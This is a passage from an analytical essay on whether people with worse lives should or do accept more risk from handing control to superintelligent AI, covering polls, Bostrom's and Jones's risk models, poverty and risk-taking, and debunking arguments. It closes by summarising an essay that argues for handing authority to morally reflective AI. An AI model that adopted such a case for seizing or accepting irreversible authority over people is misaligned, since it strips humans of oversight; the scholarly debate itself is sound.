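Some of this opposition is conditional. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of 2,000 American adults said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. That figure combines people who would accept it once it was safe with people who never would. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of questions.

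The polling firm Blue Rose Research came closer to separating fear of disaster from dislike of the intended outcome by asking just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo reports that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Only 20% found a world without work appealing, though some people in the industry present it as a benefit.

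The argument usually assumes that the farm labourer would count a long, healthy life in a world run by AI as winning his gamble, and these answers cast doubt on that. If he would hate living in such a world, even a tiny chance of disaster might be too much for him. He might also dislike AI rule but accept it in exchange for working kidneys. To find out, a poll would have to mention both AI rule and the cure. None of these pollsters offered people a stated chance of catastrophe in return for a stated benefit.

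### Differences between richer and poorer respondents

Results by living standards are even scarcer. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites one useful breakdown, from a 2020 report by Neudert, Knuutila and Howard on a survey in 142 countries. Contrary to what the argument predicts, enthusiasm for AI decision-making was highest among business and government executives (47%) and other professionals (44%), and lower among manufacturing and service workers (both 35%).

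This evidence counts only mildly against the claim. It predates the spread of chatbots, and occupation is a rough stand-in for living standards. Figures pooled across 142 countries may also partly reflect which countries have more executives. Enthusiasm for AI decisions could mean no more than wanting a computer to approve loans.

Differences by age are weak evidence in the other direction. In the Associated Press–NORC poll, Americans under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI development than those over 60, whereas in most countries that Poushter and colleagues surveyed, older people worried more about AI in daily life. One would expect this reversal if people with more years to lose were more cautious about powerful AI. But young people may instead be more worried about finding work, and the AP–NORC poll had no question about handing control to AI.

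None of these polls reports how people who are sick, dissatisfied or in physical danger feel about AI taking charge. Most of the pollsters would struggle to work this out even if they went back to their data. In a survey of about 1,000 people, 3.7% is fewer than 40 respondents, too few to divide into rich and poor.

### Trusting institutions to govern AI, or preferring AI to institutions

A woman who trusts her government may like AI because she expects officials to keep it in check. Her neighbour may think the same officials are crooks, and like AI because almost anything would be better. Both would tell a pollster that they approve of AI, but her approval depends on the officials staying in charge, while his gives him a reason to want them replaced.

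There is evidence for both attitudes. Poushter and colleagues found that excitement about AI was linked to trust in regulators in most countries, which resembles the woman's view. The neighbour's view appears in Global Dialogues, where people trust chatbots more than politicians. In the ninth round, 48.7% said one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing.

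These totals don't show that the people with the least faith in government are the ones who favour AI decisions, since someone could distrust politicians and distrust AI even more. Regional comparisons don't show that either. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes Asian participants as having more trust in AI companies and less confidence in government, and European participants as the reverse. Yet Poushter and colleagues found that Indian respondents overwhelmingly trusted their country to regulate AI. The two projects asked different questions of very different samples, and India is only one part of Asia.

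Studies of individuals have mostly dealt with regulation. Using a 2023 survey of Americans, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who trusted government more were more favourable to slowing or banning advanced AI, while people who trusted AI or AI companies more were less favourable to restrictions. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey found no reliable link between trust in government and support for regulation. Neither result shows who would prefer an AI to a parliament.

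Distrust of government could be mistaken for an effect of low living standards, because poor people often live under bad governments. If they turned out to be more willing to let AI rule, the reason might be their experience of their present rulers rather than a greater willingness to gamble. In that case, an honest human government would remove much of AI's appeal.

People who prefer AI to politicians would also have to consider who controls the AI. In the 2025 rounds of Global Dialogues, 55% of participants trusted chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Giving authority to an AI that its maker still controls could mean giving authority to a company that most participants do not trust.

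### Unstable answers and moral judgements

Few people have considered whether an AI should have final authority over their country's army. Many will make up an answer on the spot, so small details of the question can sway them. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn that results in this field depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions, whom they ask and when.

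Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members surveyed before a Harvard event gave a median estimate in the 40–60% range for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The event drew people interested in the subject, and its organisers had changed the question's wording and answer options, so much of the gap may not reflect a real difference in judgement.

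Such disagreement makes a refusal hard to interpret. Suppose an interviewer offers a gamble with a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, but the respondent privately believes the chance is really one in two. Her refusal is then weak evidence of how much risk she would accept, because she has turned down a riskier gamble than the one the interviewer described.

Mixed feelings about AI are also hard to measure. When Gallup tested a question on whether people were more hopeful or more worried about AI, participants resisted the choice. One woman in India described herself as 70% hopeful and 30% worried. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, measured perceived benefits and risks separately because a person can think AI both highly beneficial and highly dangerous. A single scale would place that person in the middle, with people who have no opinion.

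Still, the answers are not random, since Global Dialogues participants gave nearly the same average response to the "better decisions" statement in 2025 and 2026. But individuals can change their minds in both directions without moving the average, so only repeat interviews with the same people would show whether their views are settled.

Polls mostly measure what people want, welcome or oppose, and even a settled preference is not a moral judgement. The Global Dialogues question on whether AI should ever decide the rules for everyone comes closer to one. So does one of the explanations that participants endorsed most widely, that humans should decide because they are affected and the AI is not. This is a view about who is entitled to decide, whatever the respondent stands to gain. At least 45% of every demographic group the project measured agreed with it, but support could still differ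 widely between groups, since one might be at 45% and another at 80%.

### A survey that would test the claim directly

A direct test would start with the people existing surveys miss. Dreksler and colleagues note that surveys about AI starkly underrepresent the Global South, the poorer regions of the world. Interviewers would need to visit homes in perhaps ten countries, from very poor to very rich, and speak to extra people who are destitute or seriously ill. Researchers would need about 290 people in each group for every version of the question to distinguish 20% acceptance in one group from 30% in another with reasonable confidence.

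The interviewer would describe one gamble. An AI receives final authority over the budget, the courts and the army, and nobody can take that authority back. If things go well, everyone has a long, healthy life without want. If they go badly, everyone dies. If people refuse the gamble, life carries on as it is now. The interviewer would show the chance of disaster as black balls in a bag of white ones, so respondents would not have to come up with a percentage themselves. A computer would choose the number of black balls at random for each respondent. If half of the poorest group accepted a one in five chance of disaster, but half of the richest group accepted only at one in twenty, the typical risk the poorest would accept would be four times as high.

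One group of respondents should be offered the same odds and the same prize from a technology that people continue to control. If poor people took more risk there too, the finding would be about risk in general, not AI rule. Another group should be told that the AI's owners decide who receives its benefits, to show how far refusals reflect disbelief in the promised benefits. All respondents should also estimate the real chance of disaster.

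The researchers would separately measure household consumption, health, access to food, safety from violence, and satisfaction with life. They would also record age, children, religion and trust in government, since each could produce the same pattern. The best version of the study would be part of a trial that gives money to randomly chosen poor families. If the recipients became more cautious than the other families, better living standards would be the likely cause.

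Respondents would also judge whether it is right to take the gamble on behalf of everyone, including people who refuse. Half would answer this before the question about themselves, in case one answer influences the other. Respondents would also judge the same gamble for a distant country where they have nothing at stake. If poor people accepted the gamble for themselves more often than rich people did, but were no more likely to call it right, then self-interested preferences would track living standards but moral judgements would not.

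No published survey appears to do this. Lundgren and Tallberg recorded measures close to those needed (income, satisfaction with the economy and trust in government), but they asked about regulation. Global Dialogues includes questions about AI making decisions, but it has no gamble and misses people who are offline. Blue Rose Research asked about an AI-run world, but only in one rich country. So the claim that poorer people are more willing to hand over control is untested in the form the argument needs, and the little indirect evidence on AI decision-making leans against it.

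## Why people with worse lives might accept more risk

Surveys give little sign that badly off people are keener on AI, but accepting more risk could still be in their interests. The argument is that they have less to lose if AI goes wrong and more to gain if it goes right. Whether this is true depends on what success would bring, who would benefit and what failure would be like.

### Working out an acceptable risk

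Bostrom gives a simple model for deciding whether to launch superintelligent AI now or never. Without the launch, a person can expect to live L₀ more years at quality q₀, on a scale where 0 is no better than being dead and 1 can stand for a year of full health and comfort. Multiplying the two gives the person's quality-adjusted years. After a successful launch, the person can expect L₁ more years at quality q₁. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

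If x is the chance of failure, launching is better for the person when

(1 − x) × q₁ × L₁ > q₀ × L₀

which is the same as

x < 1 − (q₀ × L₀) / (q₁ × L₁)

The right-hand side is the highest risk the person should accept. The fraction in it is the share of the prize that the person already has, so someone with three-quarters of the prize should accept a risk of no more than one quarter.

Bostrom writes the formula with yearly death rates, which gives the same result if each person's rate stays constant. He assumes people have 40 years left on average. If success kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Even with no improvement in quality of life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

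That figure is for an average person. Suppose a well-off person has 50 years left at a quality of 0.9 (45 quality-adjusted years) and a badly-off person has 30 years left at 0.4 (12 quality-adjusted years). If success gives each of them 60 years at a quality of 1, the well-off person should accept a risk of up to 25% and the badly-off person up to 80%. The argument from living standards depends on this difference in stakes.

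If success gives 1,400 years, the thresholds rise to about 97% and 99%. Both people have so little compared with what they could gain that the difference between their present lives hardly matters. This is a problem for the argument, because enthusiasts for superintelligence often promise enormous benefits, and the larger the promised benefit, the less a comfortable life can justify refusing the risk.

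The result does depend on people valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who don't. In some of his models they discount the future by 3% a year, so that a year of life a century away counts for about a twentieth of a year now. In others, each extra year adds less value than the one before. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Applying his middle estimates to the two people gives these thresholds:

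| What success gives | Well-off person | Badly-off person |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 25% | 80% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 1,400 years, each extra year adding less value | 92% | 97% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 45% | 81% |

Discounting future years restores most of the gap. At 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years to someone deciding now, and the well-off person already has the equivalent of 18. So a comfortable person has a self-interested reason for caution if they care mostly about the next few decades, but very little reason if they value all future years equally.

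The thresholds also depend on the quality score of 0.4, and outsiders can easily set such a score too low. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. Giving up at most one month in twelve implies a quality score of at least 0.92. If the badly-off person rated their own life that highly, their threshold in the 60-year case would fall from 80% to about 54%.

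Old age, like poverty, lowers a person's total. A rich man of 85 with six years left at a quality of 0.9 has 5.4 quality-adjusted years, so in the 60-year case he should accept a 91% risk, more than the badly-off person. Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, although their younger populations greatly narrow the gap.

### If the gains go to other people

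So far both people have been certain to share in a success. But the badly-off person might reasonably doubt that new treatments would reach their village. Suppose that they benefit from a success with probability s, and that otherwise their life goes on as it is now. In the 60-year case, a successful launch is then worth 60s + 12(1 − s) to them, which simplifies to 12 + 48s. Their threshold becomes

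1 − 12 / (12 + 48s)

A badly-off person with an even chance of benefiting should accept a risk of up to 67%. With a one-in-four chance, they should accept up to 50%, and with a one-in-twelve chance, up to 25%, the same as a well-off person who is certain to benefit. Below one in twelve, the badly-off person should accept less risk than the well-off one, because they would face the full danger for a small chance of the reward.

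One in twelve is a low requirement, but a larger prize raises it. If success gives 1,400 years, the badly-off person should be more cautious than the well-off person unless their chance of benefiting is above about 26%. With a prize this large, each person is in effect comparing what they have with what they can expect to win. The badly-off person has about a quarter of what the well-off person has, so a chance of winning below about a quarter outweighs the advantage of having less to lose. The two thresholds differ only slightly, however. With a one-in-ten chance of benefiting, the badly-off person's threshold is still 92%.

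People who miss out on the benefits might also become worse off, rather than living as they do now. If AI did most work, a labourer might lose his wages as well as missing the cure. Suppose that in the 60-year case his 12 quality-adjusted years would fall to 6 if he were left out. He should then refuse even a launch with no risk of catastrophe, unless his chance of benefiting was above one in nine.

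### Whose interests favour an early launch

Two people who both prefer launching to never launching can still disagree about when. Suppose a successful launch would give each person 1,400 years of life, launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and five years of safety work would cut that risk to 10%. On Bostrom's simplifying assumption of a constant death rate, the well-off person has a 90% chance of surviving the wait and an 81% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. That is slightly better than the 80% they would have today, so waiting is in their interest. The badly-off person has only an 85% chance of surviving the wait and a 76% chance of surviving both, so they would do better to launch now.

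This is one reason Bostrom thinks an earlier launch is in the interests of badly off people. He thinks the same of impatient people, but in his models impatience favours an early launch only if life afterwards would be much better than life now. Otherwise it favours waiting, because impatient people value the extra centuries of life less.

People's stated preferences may still not match these interests. People disagree about the danger, and Bostrom notes that they may also disagree about how good life would be after a successful launch. Some care about future generations, and some give the answer they think others will approve of. Others may want AI sooner for profit, influence or glory, which could explain why a healthy young millionaire at an AI company wants to move quickly.

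Concern for family can change the figures a lot. Suppose the badly-off person has two children, each with 50 years ahead at a quality of 0.8, and cares about each child as much as about themselves. The family then has 92 quality-adjusted years at stake, compared with 180 if a launch gives all three 60 good years, so the parent's threshold falls from 80% to 49%. Bostrom points out that young people also have parents and grandparents they want to save, and he guesses that the two kinds of concern might roughly cancel across a whole population. But an individual parent who refuses the gamble may understand their own interests and care more about their children's.

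### Why extra money matters less to the rich

Bostrom's formula treats quality of life as a given number. Economists have a theory of how it depends on money, which they developed to explain the growth in health spending. Health's share of American spending rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) argues that this is to be expected as people get richer. A third car or another television adds little for someone who already has plenty of both, but an extra year of life gives them more time to enjoy everything they have. So as people get richer, they should become more willing to give up consumption to stay alive.

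Their formula for the value of a year of life is

u(c) = b + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is the person's consumption during the year, and death has a value of zero. γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the constant b makes life worth more than death. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the second term. When γ is above 1, a year of life is never worth more than b, however rich the person becomes.

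Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies the same formula to AI. He measures consumption in multiples of the American average, about $40,000 a year. From what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death, he estimates that they value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If γ is 2, this makes the formula

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

An average American year is therefore worth 6, and a year of limitless wealth is worth 7. Suppose an average American is offered limitless wealth for the rest of a normal lifespan, at some risk of immediate death. Their current life is already worth six-sevenths as much as the life they could win, so they should accept a risk of no more than one-seventh, or 14%. The table gives the thresholds for people at other consumption levels, and for a gamble in which success also doubles their remaining years.

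| Yearly consumption | Value of a year | Acceptable risk for limitless wealth | Acceptable risk for limitless wealth and twice the years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5 | 29% | 64% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 14% | 57% |
| $80,000 | 6.5 | 7% | 54% |
| $400,000 | 6.9 | 1% | 51% |

If AI would only make people richer, a person living on $20,000 should accept four times as much risk as a person living on $80,000. If it would also lengthen their lives, the levels of risk they should accept are much closer, because extra years are valuable to rich and poor alike. The more AI is expected to improve health, the less its appeal should depend on income.

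Jones estimates how much risk a whole society with average American consumption should accept. In his main model the danger comes all at once, when people first adopt the AI. If all goes well, consumption either grows by 10% a year instead of 2% or becomes limitless immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risks are:

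| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Limitless consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If consumption is limitless and γ is 2, Jones's figure is half the 14% from the simpler calculation, because he accounts for the growth Americans could expect without AI.

In a second model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, a figure that Jones says he made up for illustration. If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction overall. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk reaches 4%. If γ is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, when it reaches 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all for any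 of these three values of γ.

Jones concludes that people with low incomes, in poor countries or in the United States, would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. His earlier paper, *Life and Growth* (2013), applies similar reasoning to successive generations. He imagines that each generation can do research that will probably make it richer but might kill it. When γ is 1 or more, poor generations take the chance, and their descendants eventually become rich enough to stop.

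These models support the claim that the poor have more to gain relative to what they would lose, but they also suggest that income could matter less than temperament. Two people who both live on $40,000 might differ in how quickly extra consumption loses its value for them (γ). With 10% growth as the prize, one with a γ close to 1 should accept a risk of 35%, and one with a γ of 2 should accept about 5%. That gap is bigger than the one between people on $20,000 and $80,000 in the simpler gamble. If people vary this much, a survey could easily miss an effect of income even if one exists.

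A more serious problem is that the formula breaks down for the very poor. With γ at 2, the value of a year reaches zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Below that, the formula implies that a person would be better off dead. Jones acknowledges this in *Life and Growth*, but considers the level low enough to ignore. It is not low by world standards. In *On the psychology of poverty*, Haushofer and Fehr (2014) report that more than 1.5 billion people live on less than $1 a day, and it would be absurd to conclude that their lives are not worth living. With γ at 3, the value reaches zero at about $11,000. The formula may be fair for comparing a cleaner with a lawyer in Ohio, but it is a poor guide to the interests of the world's worst-off.

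The amount a person can pay for safety is also a poor measure of the value of their life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) infers from Americans' usual spending on safety that they would each pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Poor people could not pay nearly that much. In the formula with γ at 2, halving a person's consumption from $40,000 to $20,000 lowers the value of a year of their life by only a sixth, from 6 to 5, but the amount they would pay for that year falls by almost four-fifths, from $240,000 to $50,000, mainly because they need each dollar more.

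### How poor people respond to real risks

Haushofer and Fehr report that researchers have repeatedly found poorer people to be more reluctant to take risks in general. One would expect the opposite if having little made people bold. There is also some evidence that poverty causes this reluctance. In one study they describe, people who had become richer through a windfall were less averse to risk.

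Circumstances alone can make poor people avoid risk. Haushofer and Fehr point out that poor people often cannot borrow and already face dangers they cannot insure against, such as a failed harvest. A woman who owes $200 in rent on Friday has good reason to prefer a certain $200 to an even chance of $500. If she lost the bet, she might lose her home, whereas a richer woman could still pay her rent.

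Later research is more mixed. *The Psychology of Poverty* (Haushofer and Salicath, 2023) reviews six studies of how being short of money affects people's willingness to take risks. Three found no effect. Two found that people took more risks, including one study of low-income Americans just before payday. The sixth found that poor Singaporeans became less averse to risk after receiving help with their debts, which suggests that the debts had made them more cautious. Most studies of natural disasters and recessions have found that these events make people more cautious.

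The results may be mixed because poverty makes some people avoid risk and others accept it, depending on how poor they are. Suppose a family needs ten sacks of grain to get through the year. A farmer whose usual seed reliably produces eleven sacks should refuse a new variety that is equally likely to produce sixteen or eight. It is better on average, but in a bad year the family goes hungry. A neighbour whose usual seed produces only seven sacks might try a variety that is equally likely to produce eleven or one. It is worse on average, but it gives her family its only chance of having enough.

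*Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* cites James Scott's work on peasants in Southeast Asia, which described a "danger zone" below which people suffer massive losses of food, security and status. People just above the zone have a great deal to lose, while people already in it may feel they have nothing to lose.

De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, tested this idea on 472 British and French adults, who answered monthly surveys for a year. In each survey, they chose several times between an even chance of €800 and a certain sum of €100 to €700. People took fewer risks as their sense of security fell, but risk-taking rose again among the least secure. The researchers measured security by how likely people thought they were to become destitute or to lose their home or job. The pattern did not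 appear when the researchers instead compared income with unavoidable bills.

This support is modest because the bets were hypothetical and few participants were destitute. Income fell short of unavoidable bills in only 1.6% of the answers. Evidence from poorer places is suggestive but inconsistent. De Courson and colleagues cite studies in which the poorest Indian farmers were extremely willing to take risks, and in which hunger was the best predictor of risk-taking among farmers in Madagascar. Other studies in low-income countries found that poor people took fewer risks, or that poverty made no difference.

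Betting on AI also differs from betting money in what follows a loss. A farmer who loses a bet has to live through the hungry months afterwards, and fear of those months makes her cautious. In Bostrom's model, failure kills everyone. The poor would then have no hardship afterwards to fear, so their caution about money does not show that his thresholds are wrong. That caution might still affect how they answer a poll, if people who have survived by avoiding gambles are wary of this one too.

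The caution would be more directly relevant if AI failed without killing everyone. An AI that ran the economy badly might push up food prices or cut off aid. Suppose it reduced everyone's consumption by $5,000 a year. In the formula with γ at 2, someone living on $20,000 would lose nearly five times as much wellbeing as someone living on $40,000. Each dollar matters more to poor people, so they gain more from extra money and suffer more from losing it. They can therefore have more to fear from a recession even if they have less to lose in an extinction.

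The labourer with failing kidneys is like the farmer with seven sacks, because he will probably die soon if nothing changes. His healthy neighbours may be just as poor, but if they can feed their children, they are closer to the farmer with eleven. A survey that compared the poor with the rich would average his answer with theirs, so it might find no difference even if desperation had made him far more willing to gamble.

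## Whether comfort or hardship discredits a moral judgement

Even if comfortable people turned out to be warier of an AI-run world than desperate people, their wariness might still be right. To dismiss it using the argument from living standards, one has to go from "she thinks this because she is comfortable" to "so her opinion is weak evidence". Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*, which undermines a belief by explaining where it came from.

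### How debunking works

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives debunking arguments a simple structure. A person holds a belief because of a process that does not track the truth, so the process could have produced the belief even if it were false. Once the person learns this, they are no longer justified in holding the belief. One of Kahane's examples is a doting mother who would admire her son whatever he did, so her admiration is no evidence that he behaves well.

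The argument, applied to the accountant, is that she thinks an AI-run world would be wrong because she has a house, savings and a pension, and that she would have thought so even if such a world were right.

Comfort can play some part in a moral judgement without discrediting it. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which casts no doubt on relativity. Comfort may have given the accountant time to read about AI, and what she read may have convinced her. She may also have formed her view for a bad reason and kept it for a good one. If she argues that nobody could remove an AI that controlled the army, pointing to her pension does not answer her argument. Debunking has most force against someone who can only say that rule by a machine seems wrong.

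The debunker also needs evidence that comfort causes caution, but in the surveys advantaged people were, if anything, more favourable to AI than their neighbours. If attitudes to AI control follow the same pattern, the debunker's argument applies to enthusiasm about AI rather than to caution.

The accountant's circumstances may also be a good reason for a different belief. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as something that affects a belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Her savings bear on whether the gamble would be bad for her, but not on whether it would be wrong for humanity. She makes a mistake only if she treats her own potential loss as settling the moral question.

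### Why the charge applies to both sides

In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip describes a billionaire who sincerely believes that income tax is theft. The belief suits his interests so well that we should suspect motivated reasoning. People who reason this way look harder for evidence on the side they prefer, give it too much weight and explain away the rest. They usually don't notice, and feel that they have only followed the arguments. Psychologists have found motivated reasoning among people of varied political views and education levels.

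The accountant's view is convenient in this way, but so is the labourer's if he approves of the gamble. If AI is his only hope of living, he can more easily believe that the gamble is fair to everyone than that he would be wronging his neighbour's children. Hardship may make people ready for almost any change, just as comfort may attach them to the present. Nietzsche, as Kahane recalls, traced Christian morality to the resentment of the weak towards the strong, so debunkers have targeted the weak as well as the privileged.

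Worsnip argues that when opinions line up with interests, everyone involved has reason to be less confident. Vavova reaches a similar conclusion from the case of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford. Cohen noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a philosophical distinction that Harvard graduates tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. If neither university was better at finding the truth, something other than the truth was influencing at least one group. Cohen could not reassure himself by rechecking the arguments that had persuaded him at Oxford, because his training might have made them seem stronger than they were. He needed independent grounds for trusting his judgement, and the accountant and the labourer need them too.

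Debunking the accountant's view would not support the labourer's. As Kahane stresses, debunking arguments can show that someone lacks justification for a belief, but not that the belief is false. Someone who successfully debunked both views would have no evidence from either.

In practice the discount would probably be partial, and its size would depend on how far people's answers change with the facts. Suppose that people approve of AI control in these invented proportions:

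| | If AI control would be right | If AI control would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable people | 40% approve | 20% approve |
| Badly off people | 70% approve | 50% approve |

Both groups are biased, in opposite directions, but both are somewhat sensitive to the truth. A comfortable person's disapproval and a badly off person's approval should move an undecided listener by almost the same amount. A listener who starts at 50% should become 57% confident that AI control would be wrong if a comfortable person disapproves (80 ÷ (80 + 60)), and 58% confident that it would be right if a badly off person approves (70 ÷ (70 + 50)).

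Opinions that go against a group's bias are stronger evidence. A listener should be 67% confident that AI control would be right if a comfortable person approves of it, and 63% confident that it would be wrong if a badly off person disapproves. So a careful listener would give extra weight to badly off people who reject AI control and to comfortable people who accept it, except those who expect AI to bring them money or influence, since their approval is convenient too.

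### Testing for attachment to the present

Comfort could distort judgement through *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for something because it is how things already are. Ipsos suggests that some publics want to protect the status quo, which may reflect this bias, though people can have good reasons for protecting it.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews evidence that status quo bias is widespread. In one study, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some had a much more reliable supply than others. Among those with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep what they had, as did 58.3% of those with the unreliable one. Fewer than 6% of each group chose the other group's arrangement. It is therefore not safe to assume that only people who live well favour the status quo.

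Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect the bias:

1. Take something that varies by degrees, and a proposal to change it that someone thinks would make things worse.
2. Ask the person whether a change in the opposite direction would also make things worse.
3. If they say yes, ask why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
4. If they have no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

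Their main example is human intelligence. Many people think that safely raising everyone's intelligence would have bad results, but hardly any of them would want to lower it. They must therefore believe that people are already about as intelligent as they should be. This would be a surprising coincidence, since only a few of the possible levels can be better than the levels just above and below them.

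In the accountant's case, what varies is AI's authority over public decisions. Suppose AI already runs her city's traffic lights and decides which tax returns officials inspect. She opposes giving it more to do. If she would also like to take these jobs away from it, she passes the test. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass in the same way, because he opposes genetic enhancement and seems to believe that parents already have too much influence over their children. If the accountant thinks AI has exactly the right amount of authority now, she needs to explain why.

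She could point to the cost of switching. Bostrom and Ord accept that the United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better, and rebuilding courts and ministries around an AI would cost far more than replacing road signs. But Bostrom and Ord also warn that people easily exaggerate such costs, which a society pays once while the benefits continue.

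She has a stronger answer if she appeals to risk. An uncertain change may turn out better than anyone hoped, so uncertainty alone is not enough. She has to believe that the expected losses outweigh the expected gains. That is easier to believe about a change that could kill everyone, or that nobody could undo, than about most reforms.

Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because it is less surprising if the best level lies within a wide range. The accountant could accept AI control of the buses and hospital waiting lists, and still think that giving it final authority over the army goes far past the best level. The test therefore challenges someone who rejects every small extension of AI's authority, but hardly challenges someone who rejects only a complete handover. It also deals only with consequences, so if the accountant thinks that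 people have a right to govern themselves, she can reject AI rule even if it would produce better results.

Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, takes costs and risks into account. A version for AI might begin with a lasting illness that clouds the judgement of officials everywhere. Governments respond by giving a well-tested AI the final say over budgets, which keeps decisions as good as they were before. Years later the illness fades, and budgets will be better than ever if the AI keeps its authority. If the accountant would let the AI keep it, she has a strong reason to favour giving AI that authority now, without any illness. If she would take it back, status quo bias is unlikely to explain her objection, because by then AI control is the status quo.

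Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their opponents could accuse them of the opposite bias, in favour of novelty. A similar check on the labourer would be to ask whether he would also approve of a general who promised hospitals and abolished elections. If he would welcome any upheaval that came with such a promise, his approval of AI control is little evidence that AI is fit to rule.

### What disadvantaged people may know

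If one university had taught philosophy better than the other, Cohen could have given more weight to its graduates' views. Similarly, the labourer's judgement would deserve more trust than the accountant's if his position gave him better access to the relevant facts.

*Standpoint theory* offers a reason to think that comfort might discredit a moral judgement. Its central claim, as Wylie (2012) describes it in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, is that people whom a society marginalises may know better than privileged people "in a number of respects". For example, a cleaner has to learn her employers' habits and moods to keep her job, but they can employ her for years without learning where she lives.

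Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, separates two versions of the claim. The more modest version is that a disadvantaged position brings some advantages in knowledge. The more ambitious one concerns a *standpoint*, a critical understanding of how a society works that people can develop from such a position. Toole argues that people have to achieve a standpoint, and that people who are not marginalised can do so too. Standpoint theorists do not believe that disadvantage automatically makes people wiser. Tilton (2024) points out in *That's Above My Paygrade* that this belief could not explain why some marginalised people accept ideologies that justify their oppression.

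The labourer plausibly knows more than the accountant about several things that bear on AI control. He knows what his life is like. Outsiders may underrate it, as they did with the elderly hospital patients, so knowing it may make the gamble less attractive to him. He also knows how institutions fail. The accountant may read that the labourer's district has a clinic, while the labourer knows that its dialysis machine has been broken since March. He may also have lived under officials he could not challenge or remove, which could make him more wary of an AI with final authority.

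His experience of poverty doesn't obviously help him judge whether an AI system is safe, such as whether one that behaves well in tests will still do so once it controls an army. The accountant's comfortable life doesn't help her judge this either, so the gap in his knowledge is no reason to prefer her judgement. His experience is useful but incomplete for judging how the gains would be shared. He has seen new medicines reach the capital and not his village, which is some evidence about what would happen to a cure. But the outcome would also depend on who owned the AI, what the law required and what the AI did, and he has no special knowledge of these.

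Critics doubt that the theory is coherent or necessary. Cormick (2022) asks in the title of a paper, *Can Standpoint Epistemology Avoid Inconsistency, Circularity, and Unnecessariness?* The theory might seem circular because we must know whom society oppresses to decide who sees it most clearly, but we need a clear view of society to know whom it oppresses. It may also seem unnecessary if ordinary evidence can confirm what the labourer says, because anyone could then have found it out.

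For the worst-off, the circle is fairly easy to escape, because a doctor can recognise hunger or untreated kidney failure without a theory of oppression. Experience of hardship can still be necessary, since people gather evidence only on the questions they think to ask. An official who has never needed dialysis may not think to count the days when the machine is broken. The blog post *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* suggests that social position can also be a useful proxy when there is no direct way to tell who has the relevant experience.

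These replies are good reasons to ask the labourer about his clinic and to believe him over the ministry, but they are not reasons to think him a better judge of whether AI should rule, because that depends on safety as much as on clinics.

### Arguments that stand apart from the arguer

The competence argument for handover does not depend on how well anyone lives now. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, sets out a fuller version of it. Bentham's Bulldog is the pseudonym of the blogger Matthew Adelstein.

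The essay argues that people did not evolve to be good, but developers could train AI to be far more honest and compassionate than any person. A superintelligent AI would also understand hard problems better, and could act in time when events moved too fast for human governments. Every past society has committed grave wrongs without recognising them, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants AI that reflects on moral questions and changes its mind, rather than AI that preserves today's values along with their mistakes.

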